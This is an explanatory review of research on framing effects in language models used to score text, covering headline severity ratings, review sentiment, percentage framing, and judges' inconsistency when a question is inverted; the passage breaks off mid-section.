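# Framing effects in language models that score text, and whether asking a model to reconsider removes them

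## What is a framing effect, and how can it enter a score given by a language model?

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how a matter is presented, when the relevant facts stay the same. Psychologists have documented such effects for more than forty years in students, patients, physicians and survey respondents. They could also occur in language models, which companies and researchers now use to score news, reviews, social media posts and the writing of other models. If wording changes a score, it can also affect decisions based on that score.

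### How a language model produces a score

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A user gives it a prompt, which contains instructions and any material to work on, and the model produces a continuation. To get a score, the user names a quality and a scale in the prompt, pastes in the text, and reads the number in the reply. A model used this way is called a scoring model, or "LLM judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

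*Hybrid News Sentiment Engine* (2026), which describes a system for reading market news, gives a typical prompt. The system can send the model a headline, with no other information about the event, and ask it to score the sentiment "from -1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive)". The prompt also asks for a confidence level and some keywords, all in a fixed format. The system then takes a weighted average of the score and two other signals that need less computation.

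Harder judgements usually need a rubric, a written list of what a text must do to earn its marks. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes the general setup as a fixed model, a human-written rubric, a scale with a lowest and a highest mark, and human scores to check the results against. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI research assistants, each rubric item has a weight and the judge marks it pass or fail. A report's score is the weight of the items it passes divided by the total weight, so a report that passes items worth 3 and 1 and fails one worth 2 gets 4/6, or about 0.67. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) distinguishes such pointwise scoring, in which the judge marks one text by itself, from pairwise ranking, in which it picks the better of two.

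People act on these scores. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) describes a common practice in which a model labels headlines positive or negative and the labels are turned into trading signals. In one system, a label leads directly to a bet that the stock will rise or fall. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) cites work by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which scores from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, predicted how prices first reacted to headlines and how they drifted afterwards, especially for smaller stocks and bad news.

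In content moderation, the score is often a verdict on whether a post breaks the rules. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) relayed a report that Meta would send more of its human review work to language models by the end of the year. Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) recounts that Meta staff complained of systems that miss nuance and remove posts they should leave up, while the company said that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans. A moderation system that handles nuance badly is a natural place to look for framing effects, though neither the staff's complaints nor the company's figure is about framing itself.

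### The disease problem

The standard demonstration of a framing effect comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. In the version given to the first group (152 people), one program would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option.

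A second group of 155 people chose between the same programs, described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option. Every option in both versions saves 200 people on average, and the certain option is the same program in each, yet support for it was 50 percentage points lower in the second group.

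Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional unit counts for less than the one before. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer the sure rescue to the gamble. But 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so people prefer the gamble to the sure loss. The wording sets the reference point, because people start from everyone dead when the outcomes are described as lives saved and from everyone alive when they are described as deaths.

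These answers break the principle of invariance, which *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) states as "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". If a person would agree on reflection that two descriptions present the same problem, that person's choices should match even without the reflection.

The 1986 paper also reports a medical example from McNeil and colleagues, who gave people figures for two lung cancer treatments. Only 18% preferred radiation to surgery when the figures were given as survival rates, compared with 44% when the same figures were given as death rates. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients, so knowing the subject did little to prevent it. Tversky and Kahneman's remedy is to convert every version into a canonical representation, meaning one standard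 form such as survival rates, before judging it, but people do not do this spontaneously.

The disease result is less consistent than textbooks suggest. The option "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, which tested 81 variants of such problems, suggests that omissions like this partly cause the framing effect. The usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the options mention the good outcomes, the bad ones or both.

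### Other kinds of framing

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, divided framing effects into three types. The disease problem is an example of risky choice framing, in which people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, with both described as gains or both as losses. Attribute framing describes one property of a single object in positive or negative terms. For example, people rate beef more highly when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". Goal framing is used to persuade. A campaign for seatbelts can stress the benefits of wearing one or the dangers of not wearing one, and stressing the dangers usually works better, according to Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*.

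The beef example is a better guide to scoring models than the disease example, because a model that rates a headline judges one object on one scale and has no gamble to accept or refuse. If the beef result carries over, scores should rise with a favorable label like "lean" and fall with an unfavorable one like "fat".

Researchers who study the news media use "framing" more broadly. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient (noticeable or memorable) to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. In Entman's example, American foreign news coverage during the Cold War usually presented certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, passed moral judgement on them and recommended support for the other side. Entman adds that omissions from a frame can matter as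 much as what it includes.

The psychologists keep the facts fixed and change the words, while a newspaper that frames a story as Entman describes may well change which facts the reader gets. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, named these two kinds of framing separately. Equivalence framing (Druckman writes "equivalency") uses different but logically equivalent phrases, such as 5% unemployment and 95% employment. Emphasis framing stresses some relevant considerations over others. For instance, people's opinions of a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether they hear about it as a matter of free speech or of public safety.

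Suppose a model rates the severity of an event from 1 to 5, and gives a 2 to "90% of patients survived the operation" and a 4 to "10% of patients died in the operation". Each sentence is true exactly when the other is, so the correct score is the same for both. We can therefore tell that at least one of the model's scores is wrong without knowing the correct one.

The headlines "Factory fire injures three" and "Factory fire out within the hour" can both be accurate reports of the same fire, but they tell the reader different things, and a careful human would probably score them differently too. Calling that difference a bias requires an outside standard, such as the score the model gives after reading the full story. Real headlines often mix the two kinds of framing, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, a study of models that rate Chinese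 news.

What the user asked for also matters. A user who asks for the sentiment of a headline is arguably asking about its tone, in which case gloomier wording should get a lower score. The framing becomes a problem when a trader treats that score as a measure of the event the headline reports.

### When the choice of words is evidence

There is a serious objection to treating different responses to logically equivalent wordings as inconsistent. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, build on earlier work by McKenzie and Nelson to argue that logical equivalence is the wrong test. A listener learns both what a sentence says and that the speaker chose it over an equivalent one. If speakers have reasons for choosing one wording over another, the choice leaks information to the listener.

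The argument is a short piece of probability. Let C be some background fact that matters to the listener, and suppose speakers are more likely to use wording A when C is true than when it is false:

$$P(\text{“A”} \mid C) > P(\text{“A”} \mid \text{not } C)$$

By Bayes's rule, hearing A then makes C more probable, and hearing the alternative, B, makes it less probable, so a rational listener should respond differently to the two.

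Speakers tend to describe an outcome by what came up more often than they expected. *Framing Effects and Rationality*, by Sher and McKenzie, reports an experiment in which people rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had the reverse. When black came up three times out of six, 83% of those with mostly white dice described the outcome by the number of blacks, against 36% of those with mostly black dice. A listener who initially thought the two dice equally likely should therefore put the chance of a mostly white die at about 70% after hearing "black three times out of six", but at about 21% after hearing "white three times out of six".

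Likewise, a writer is more likely to say "10% of patients died" when 10% is high for that operation, so a reader who rates the outcome as more severe may be drawing a sound conclusion. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that readers do draw such inferences. In the study, 597 people read a report that girls do as well as boys at math, or that boys do as well as girls. The first wording implies that boys are the standard. People who scored higher on a separate test of reading such hints were more likely to rate the group used as the standard as naturally better at math.

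Some participants pointed to these sentences as an influence on their answer. The effect was weaker among them but did not disappear. In this group, 51% chose boys after the first wording and 29% after the second, compared with 77% and 35% among everyone else. A second experiment with non-stereotyped groups confirmed that participants who pointed to the sentences showed a smaller effect only when there was a stereotype to discount.

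It is unsettled how far leakage excuses framing effects in general. The case is strong for attribute framing, but Sher and McKenzie say they do not know how far it applies to the disease problem. There is some leakage there as well, since in a preliminary experiment 81% of people who preferred the sure option described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble.

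Anyone testing a scoring model can address this objection by adding the missing information to both versions. If both also state that the usual death rate for this operation is 10%, the choice between "survived" and "died" is no longer a clue to whether the figure is high, and a shift in the severity score is much harder to justify. Without such an addition, a model that scores equivalent wordings differently is still inconsistent about the stated facts, but it may be making a reasonable guess about the unstated ones.

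### Where the frame can sit, and how to measure its effect

A frame can enter through the text, as in the examples of patients and factories, or through the question. Druckman cites surveys from the mid-1970s in which 44 to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech but only about 22% would "forbid" it. Asking a model how misleading an article is may likewise produce a different answer from asking how accurate it is.

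Finally, a framing effect can enter through whatever surrounds the text, such as a label naming its source, someone else's opinion of it, or an earlier score. A number seen beforehand can pull a later judgement towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested for this by asking models to set a budget, either with no number beforehand or after a question about whether they would allocate more than, say, 87%.

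Their design is the usual way to isolate a frame. They wrote two versions of each item, identical except for the part meant to cause the bias, and put each to the model in a separate call, so that the first answer could not influence the second. Two such versions form a matched pair. If $s(A_i)$ and $s(B_i)$ are the scores for the two versions of item $i$, the framing gap over $n$ pairs is the average difference:

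$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[s(A_i) - s(B_i)\bigr]$$

Suppose the "died" versions (A) of three items get severity scores of 4, 3 and 5, and the "survived" versions (B) each get 3. The differences are 1, 0 and 2, so the gap, which is their average, is 1 point. The tester has to decide in advance which version counts as A, because otherwise the sign of the gap is meaningless. A gap of zero doesn't rule out large framing effects, because differences of +2 and −2 average to zero. The gap alone also doesn't show whether the A scores are too high or the B scores too low.

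In a review step, the user asks the model to reconsider the score it has just given, often with a reminder to watch for bias. Researchers call the revision intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no new facts or outside feedback. Comparing the gap between the two versions' scores before and after the review shows its effect. A fall from 1 point to 0.2 means the scores have become more consistent, while a move from 1 to −0.6 is an over-correction, because the model now scores the "survived" versions as more severe. In ordinary use, the model reviews a single version and can't compare it with the other version, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's reflective decision maker sees both descriptions and only needs to recognise them as the same.

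## How far do scores move when only the wording of the text changes?

In November 2026, Zhou and Zhang reported how four Chinese language models rated the severity of news events from 1 to 5 when only the headline changed. Emotional wording raised the average rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points, depending on the model, and positive wording lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52. Shifts of that size can change the outcome in any system with a cutoff. If software flags every event rated 4 or above, the average shift from emotional wording is enough for all four models to flag an event that scores 3.4 under a neutral headline.

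### How common loaded headlines are

Before the experiment, Zhou and Zhang measured how strongly Chinese outlets frame their headlines. They collected headlines published between January and September 2026 by Xinhua, China News Service and Jingchu Net, removed duplicates and invalid entries, and sorted the remaining 63,926 into five levels. Level 1 is objective description, level 2 adds wording that leans one way, level 3 uses emotional or numerical shock, level 4 uses suspense or threat, and level 5 combines several kinds of manipulation.

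Levels 4 and 5 made up 17.2% of headlines at Jingchu Net, 10.1% at China News Service and 6.8% at Xinhua. Health news had the largest share (25.2%), compared with 7.3% for finance. The most common device was a shocking number, found in 20.7% of all headlines. Zhou and Zhang report close agreement between their coding and a gold standard, but the public dataset leaves out the label for each headline, so outsiders can't recheck these shares.

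### Five headlines for one event

For the experiment, Zhou and Zhang took 30 real events and invented 30 more, with a card of facts for each. They then wrote five headlines per event. They print no examples, so this set is invented to show the pattern:

- Neutral: "Flood damages 212 homes in river town"
- Negative verb: "Flood ravages 212 homes in river town"
- Emotional, with an approximate number: "Heartbreak as flood wrecks hundreds of homes"
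- Positive: "Most homes in river town escape flood"
- Passive: "212 homes in river town damaged by flood"

Only the passive version clearly means the same thing as the neutral one. The emotional version replaces an exact count with a vaguer, more alarming one, and the positive version mentions the homes that stayed dry, so most of the experiment tests emphasis framing.

Zhou and Zhang also used 29 pairs of naturally occurring headlines, each with one objective and one manipulative version. The models rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was, both on five-point scales. Each model answered every question five times, with a little randomness in its answers. The main experiment produced 16,591 valid answers. The table gives average differences from the neutral headline, in points. The last column shows how much the severity shift shrank when the model also received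 the article.

| Model | Misleadingness, negative verb | Severity, emotional | Severity, positive | Reduction with article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | +1.06 | +0.65 | −0.47 | 75% |
| Dots3-note-preview | +0.85 | +0.88 | −0.52 | 80% |
| MiMo-v2.5-pro | +0.70 | +0.76 | −0.47 | 54% |
| LongCat-2.0 | +0.33 | +0.71 | −0.34 | 64% |

All four models ranked the headline versions in the same order of misleadingness. The negative and emotional versions scored highest, at about the same level, followed by the positive, neutral and passive versions. In the natural pairs, the manipulative headline scored 0.59 to 1.32 points higher than the objective one.

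These shifts in misleadingness scores are hard to call a bias, because a headline that says a flood "ravaged" homes may be more misleading than one that says it "damaged" them. Severity scores are a better test of bias, because the model is rating the event, which is the same in both headlines.

In the natural pairs, the manipulative headline raised severity scores by 0.19 to 0.54 points, or 0.36 on average across the four models, compared with 0.75 for the emotional headlines written for the experiment. The 0.75 figure probably overstates how much wording would shift a model's scores on ordinary news.

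### From a headline pair to a framing gap

Take the emotional and positive flood headlines as a matched pair, and suppose DeepSeek gives the neutral headline a severity of 3.00. If this event moves by the model's published averages, the emotional headline gets 3.65 and the positive one 2.53. The framing gap is the difference between them:

$$G = 3.65 - 2.53 = 0.65 - (-0.47) = 1.12$$

The published shifts are enough to calculate the gap because the starting score cancels out. The same subtraction gives gaps of 1.40 points for Dots, 1.23 for MiMo and 1.05 for LongCat. The average of the four gaps is 1.20 points, or 30% of the scale's range.

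Compared with the neutral headline, emotional wording raises scores by 0.75 points on average and positive wording lowers them by 0.45, which together make up the gap. This split is only meaningful if the neutral headline gives the right score, and no one has established that. These figures are averages over many events, so a single pair could move by two points or not at all.

### When the model can read the article

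Giving the models the article along with the headline cut the severity shift by 54 to 80%. Zhou and Zhang do not say whether these percentages are for the emotional headlines, the positive ones or both. If they are for the emotional ones, the remaining shift is about 0.16 points for DeepSeek, 0.18 for Dots, 0.26 for LongCat and 0.35 for MiMo.

Alarming words in a headline can be a fair clue to the event when a model sees only the headline, but not once it has the article. The part of the shift that disappeared when the article was added may therefore have been reasonable guesswork, while the part that remained is harder to defend. The shift may also have shrunk because the headline counts for less when it is a small part of a long prompt. Adding an irrelevant text of the same length instead would help to separate the two explanations, but the study has no such condition.

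Giving a model more to read does not always reduce the framing effect. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave models a choice between a safe option and a gamble, worded as gains or as losses. With nothing more to read, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording. When they could first open two of seven information cards, the gap shrank in all six models, falling from 69 points to 2 in Qwen3 235B. But with four cards, GPT-4o-mini's gap was 66 points, compared with 60 with none. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, which may have narrowed the gap by pushing models towards the safe option under either wording.

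### How firm the headline figures are

Zhou and Zhang also asked 20 people to rate headlines for the 30 real events, collecting 600 ratings. People rated the negative-verb headlines 0.76 points more misleading than the neutral ones. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 1.18, which covers nearly the whole range of shifts in the four models (0.33 to 1.06). So we can't tell whether the wording affects people more or less than the models, and Zhou and Zhang say the sample is too small to claim that the effects are equivalent. The comparison covers only misleadingness, so we can't compare the models' severity shifts with people's.

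The study has other weaknesses, most of which Zhou and Zhang point out. Several versions change more than one thing, so it is unclear how much of the emotional version's effect comes from the emotion and how much from the rounded number. Ratings of the same event are not independent, and the published differences have no confidence intervals that account for this. Zhou and Zhang warn that a better analysis could widen or narrow the range across models. They report that each reduction from adding the article is statistically significant but don't explain how the test handled the repeated events.

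The models may also have been trained on text about some of the real stories. In a separate check, their answers reflected knowledge of the underlying facts in 7.3% to 24.7% of cases, depending on the model. Scores for the invented events moved in parallel with scores for the real ones, so prior exposure is unlikely to explain the main result. It is unknown whether the effect sizes hold for other languages or later models. In a study of judgements of headline authenticity, however, Abels and Lenaerts found little framing effect from some headlines.

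### Reviews with a second clause

Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) compared models with people more closely in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* by giving both the same sentences. Their dataset, WildFrame, uses Amazon reviews instead of news because readers bring political leanings to news. The January 2026 version of the study covers eleven models.

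The study used 500 clearly positive and 500 clearly negative sentences. GPT-4 added a clause with the opposite sentiment to each one, leaving the original words unchanged. Five crowd workers per sentence then judged whether the expanded version was positive or negative overall. The models did the same task but could also answer "neutral".

WildFrame tests whether models change their labels on the same sentences as people do after a clause is added. One reviewer wrote "Given the price, I can't complain at all", and the added clause said that the product's quality was poor. Four out of five people labeled the result negative. They were surely right to take the clause into account, and a model that changes its label here has not made a mistake, because the clause reports a defect that the original sentence leaves out.

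Model answers tracked human answers to a fair extent, with a correlation of at least 0.52 in every model, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. GPT-3.5 was lowest at 0.52, followed by GPT-4o at 0.57. The newer GPT-5-mini reached 0.61, about level with some small open models, so the GPT models were generally the least human-like. Human answers account for only about 27 to 37% of the variation in these three models' answers (the square of each correlation). A correlation is also a poor guide to the size of the effect, because a model could shift far more often than people and still shift most on the same sentences.

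People and every model except GPT-4o were swayed more by a positive clause after a negative sentence than by a negative clause after a positive one. Lior and colleagues connect this with consumer research, which found that positive framing works better when the subject feels close, as it does in a first-person review. The difference could also arise because GPT-4 writes more persuasive positive clauses than negative ones, since the design has no step that makes the two equally strong.

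Lior and colleagues looked at sentences that all five people rated the same way but GPT-5-mini rated differently. People rated "I love it! But it's too expensive" as positive, while the model rated it negative. When a sentence about the trauma of childhood abuse ended with a remark about resilience, people rated it positive, but the model still rated it negative.

Lior and colleagues also tried other versions of the added clauses. When a second model reworded a clause but kept its facts, fewer than 30% of the positive and negative labels changed. When it wrote a new reframing with different information, about 55% of labels changed. New information therefore seems to affect the labels more than new wording does, although rewording alone still changed a good many.

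### The same percentage stated two ways

Using numbers is the strictest way to hold the facts fixed. Malberg and colleagues did this in 2024, in one part of their benchmark of cognitive biases. A model plays a manager who rates something on a seven-point scale, based on one percentage. One version gives the favorable percentage and the other gives the unfavorable remainder. In an invented example, a supplier delivers 92% of orders on time, or delivers 8% late. The benchmark has 1,000 such pairs across 200 business scenarios, and Malberg and colleagues tested twenty models on it.

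They report the result as a ratio. With $a_1$ as the rating under the favorable wording and $a_2$ as the rating under the unfavorable one, the score for a pair is

$$b = \frac{k\,(a_1 - a_2)}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

where $k$ is 1 or −1 and corrects for the order of the answer options. The average framing score was 0.41, compared with 0.01 for a program that answered at random. GPT-4o scored 0.48, Claude 3 Haiku 0.44 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.38. Llama 3.2 1B scored only 0.10, but it failed to choose an option in a third of all the benchmark's tests, so its low score is poor evidence of steadiness.

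Ratings of 5 and 3 give a ratio of 0.40, close to the average. But ratings of 2 and 1 give 0.50 and ratings of 7 and 6 give 0.14, although both pairs are one point apart, so readers can't convert the published average back into points on the scale. Malberg and colleagues also don't tell the model what rate is normal, so it might reasonably take "8% late" as a hint that 8% is high.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, reran five of these framing pairs on seven newer models, including versions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The average shift was −0.336 of the scale's width, or about two points on a seven-point scale. Kraishan describes this as a reversed framing effect, in which models move in the opposite direction from people.

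That reading may be wrong, because Malberg and colleagues subtract the rating under unfavorable wording from the rating under favorable wording, and Kraishan subtracts in the opposite order. Unless Kraishan changed the correction for direction to match, an ordinary framing effect would come out negative in Kraishan's results. The size of the effect is interesting in either direction, though it rests on only five pairs.

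Zhang, Cui and colleagues published a larger and more careful test, *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, in October 2026. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, in which someone is considering a risky step. The scenarios gave either the chance of a good outcome (20, 40, 60 or 80%) or the matching chance that it would not happen. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommended for or against the step (or said they were uncertain) and rated its risk from 1 to 5.

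Wording the chance as a loss raised the risk rating by 0.285 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.259 to 0.311), and the average shift was upward in all seven models. The shift was largest when success was unlikely, at 0.535 points for a 20% chance of success compared with 0.109 for an 80% chance. One possible reason is that the loss wording contains a large number in the first case ("80% chance of not succeeding") and a small one in the second, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

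The recommendation itself changed in 32.4% of cases, most often from uncertain under gain wording to advising against the step under loss wording. Only 0.63% of all cases went all the way from yes to no, so a test that counted only complete reversals would have missed almost the whole effect.

Framing can also affect a model much more in one task than in another. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, were largely unaffected by gain or loss wording when they chose between gambles with stated payoffs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of these models, but in the test by Zhang and colleagues it changed its recommendation in 32.6% of cases, or 14.1% in a smaller run with conversational prompts. Scoring text is probably closer to giving advice than to choosing between gambles, because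 a model can calculate a gamble's average payoff but has no similar calculation for the severity of a flood.

### How much of this is ordinary noise?

Language models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, and small changes in wording can affect their answers even when the changes favor neither side. To check for the first problem, Zhang and colleagues gave three models the same prompts several times. Repeated answers disagreed 7.1% of the time, and also changing the wording between gain and loss raised that to 34.3%.

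In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicting duties, then reframed the text in ways meant to preserve the facts. On average, 28.6% of decisions flipped. They also tested three small open models on plain paraphrases with no intended slant, which flipped about 18% of decisions, averaged across the published results. So a good part of the 28.6% is plain sensitivity to wording.

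Text rewritten to reflect a particular value, such as safety or free expression, flipped 36 to 47% of decisions, about twice as many as paraphrases did. More vivid wording flipped 9 to 17%, no more than paraphrases, although Hwang and colleagues note that it more often produced a large change in the underlying probabilities. The value-based rewrites may also change what the text claims. In one of their examples, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes a contested idea that opens a debate, which seems to drop the claim of harm.

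This kind of noise affects the Chinese severity figures less than it affects flip rates. A change in either direction counts as a flip, so random changes raise the flip rate. In a framing gap, random changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. A shift of at least 0.65 points across 60 events, in the same direction in all four models, is therefore unlikely to be an accident of phrasing. It could still reflect what the emotional headlines seemed to report about the event.

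### Which results can be compared

In the Chinese headline study, WildFrame and the attribute-framing test by Malberg and colleagues, favorable wording tends to make a model judge the matter more favorably, whether that means a lower severity score, a more positive label or a higher rating. Unfavorable wording tends to do the opposite. The sizes of these effects can't be meaningfully ranked, because a shift of 0.75 points, a correlation of 0.52 and a ratio of 0.41 measure different things.

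| Study | Are the facts the same? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Zhang | Same event, but headlines may stress or omit different facts | Shift in points on a 1–5 scale |
| Lior and colleagues | No, the added clause brings new information | Agreement between model and human labels |
| Malberg and colleagues | Yes, the two figures are logically equivalent | Ratio based on a 1–7 scale |

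Positive clauses moved scores more than negative ones in the reviews, while emotional headlines moved severity scores more than positive ones in the Chinese study. These results don't conflict, because neither study matched its positive and negative wording for strength, and the stronger wording may have had the larger effect in each.

The fairest available comparison is between the Chinese study and the newer probability test by Zhang and colleagues, since both use five-point scales. In the Chinese study, the gap between emotional and positive headlines was 1.20 points, about four times the 0.285 points from restating a probability in the newer test. This fits the idea that loose reframing moves scores more because it also changes what the model learns about the event. But the models, languages and questions all differ, so the ratio is only suggestive.

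A cleaner comparison would give the same models all three kinds of text and report every result in points. WildFrame and the tests from Malberg and colleagues are public, but someone would have to write new headline pairs or obtain the originals, because the public Chinese dataset contains neither the article texts nor the labels.

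## How far do scores move when the question or the stated source changes?

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 scoring models whether a text has some property and, in a separate call, whether it lacks that property. (The study is separate from *Framing Matters*, whose first author is also called Hwang.) GPT-5 contradicted itself on about one item in seventeen. Some small open models did so on more than half of items, which is more often than if they had answered at random. Because only the question changes, a shift can't come from new information about the event, as some of the shifts between headlines could.

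### Toxic or non-toxic?

The 14 judges were four OpenAI models, six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and four of Meta's Llama 3 models. In one task, each judge read 1,000 online comments and answered whether each was toxic and, separately, whether it was non-toxic. In other tasks, the judges assessed whether an answer was truthful, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a chatbot's reply gave usable help with a prohibited goal. Each prompt included an instruction to think step by step and give a one-sentence reason before the yes or no.

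A consistent judge says yes to one question of each pair and no to the other. Hwang and colleagues define inconsistency as the share of pairs that get the same answer twice. Acquiescence bias is a tendency to say yes whichever way the question runs, and they measure it as the share of yes answers over both questions, minus one half. If $p_{YY}$ is the share of items that get two yeses and $p_{NN}$ the share that get two noes, then

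$$\text{inconsistency} = p_{YY} + p_{NN}, \qquad \text{acquiescence} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_{YY} - p_{NN})$$

The second formula follows because a consistent pair always contains exactly one yes, so only inconsistent pairs can move the total away from one half.

Suppose a judge is asked both "is this toxic?" and "is this non-toxic?" about each of 100 comments. It answers consistently on 90, calling 45 of them toxic, but answers yes to both questions on 2 comments and no to both on 8. Its inconsistency is 10% and its acquiescence is −3 points. A platform that asks "is this toxic?" and removes every yes would take down 47 comments. If it asks "is this non-toxic?" and removes every no, it would take down 53. The choice of question changes the outcome for 10 comments.

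The table gives results for six of the judges. The first three columns show inconsistency in percent, and the last shows acquiescence in percentage points.

| Judge | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Average of four tasks | Acquiescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 3.2 | 5.69 | −0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 5.77 | −1.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.2 | 7.89 | +2.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 70.9 | 26.42 | −3.53 |
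| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7 | 44.9 | 59.51 | −18.22 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 34.2 | 66.29 | +0.19 |

Larger models are generally more consistent, but not always. Qwen 2.5 14B gives contradictory judgments on 71% of the toxicity pairs, while the 7B version does so on under 6%. Anyone who chooses a judge model by its average result would miss this failure.

Random variation explains little of this, at least in GPT-5-mini. When that model answered identical prompts three times, its verdicts disagreed on 0.8% of items, compared with 5.69% when the question was flipped. Judges were also inconsistent when the two questions were exact opposites. The truthfulness questions differ only by the word "not", yet 13 of the 14 judges were less consistent on them than on the toxicity questions, where a mildly rude comment might deserve a no to both "toxic" and "non-toxic".

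All four OpenAI models lean towards no and all four Llama models lean towards yes. Hwang and colleagues treat this as a difference between model families, although the leanings are mostly a point or two and have no confidence intervals. When tasks are weighted by size, GPT-5 answered no to both questions on roughly 3.7% of items and yes to both on 1%, while Llama 3.3 70B answered no to both on 1.8% and yes to both on 6.6%. Some Qwen models lean towards yes and others towards no. A low acquiescence score isn't evidence that a model judges consistently. Llama 3.2 1B constantly contradicts itself but has almost no acquiescence bias, because its double yeses and double noes cancel out.

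The judges' written reasons did not reveal the problem. In one case, GPT-5 assessed a reply to a request for a video game glorifying violence against civilians. Asked whether the reply gave concrete guidance, GPT-5 said yes, citing specific design elements. Asked whether the reply avoided concrete guidance, it also said yes, because the description was only high-level. In another case, it said no to both questions, calling the reply too vague the first time and specific enough to be actionable the second. Each reason would look sensible on its own. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such reversals are.

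### Questions that suggest an answer

Many questions include a candidate answer. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters whether that candidate is right. In one case, a person wants to bring a small claims action against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks whom to name. The legal experts who built the test classify this as a courts question. A model might see "Is this a courts question?" (right answer: yes) or "This is not a courts question, correct?" (no), or the same two questions with the tempting but wrong label "consumer" (no and yes, respectively).

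With paraphrases and added premises, each case produces about 63 yes/no questions. Nine open models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), answered 52 to 61% of these questions correctly on average. No model correctly answered every question about any case.

That zero is less informative than it sounds. A program that always says yes would also complete no cases, and it would get half of these questions right without reading the text, which is close to the models' averages. The test is also hard to pass. A model with 99% accuracy on each question and independent errors would complete only about 53% of cases.

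The multiple-choice version, with about 33 questions per case, better illustrates how two models can have similar averages while differing greatly in how many of their answers depend on the phrasing. Gemma 3 27B answered 58.4% of questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 58.8%, but Llama got every question right on 31.1% of cases, compared with 14.2% for Gemma. If Llama's errors had fallen at random, it would have gotten every question right on almost no cases. Evidently it answers some cases correctly however the questions are worded, and most of its errors fall on the rest.

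Naming the right answer raised multiple-choice accuracy to 70–90%, from 55–62% for a neutral question. Naming a wrong answer lowered it to 48–62%, although two of the nine models did slightly better than on the neutral question. The loss of accuracy came mainly from the question itself. Accuracy fell as low as 27.5%, in Mistral 7B, when Kim and colleagues asked whether a wrong option was the answer. The same model got 85.2% right when they kept the question neutral and added a premise meant to favour a wrong option.

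Across the nine models, accuracy with these slanted premises was 67 to 85%, higher than with no premise. So the premises can't have been very misleading, and they may have helped by pointing the models to relevant parts of the case.

Some deference to a question like "is this a consumer question?" could be sensible, because the person asking may have a reason to think so. There was less reason to defer here, because the models were given the whole case and experts had already decided the answer. The results cover only open models that had to answer immediately, without reasoning first, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

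### The dispute over yes-no bias

Language models giving moral advice tend to answer no both when asked whether to do something and when asked whether not to do it. The technology news site 404 Media explained this finding with the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. The two questions were whether to leave the meeting to help and whether to stay in the meeting rather than help.

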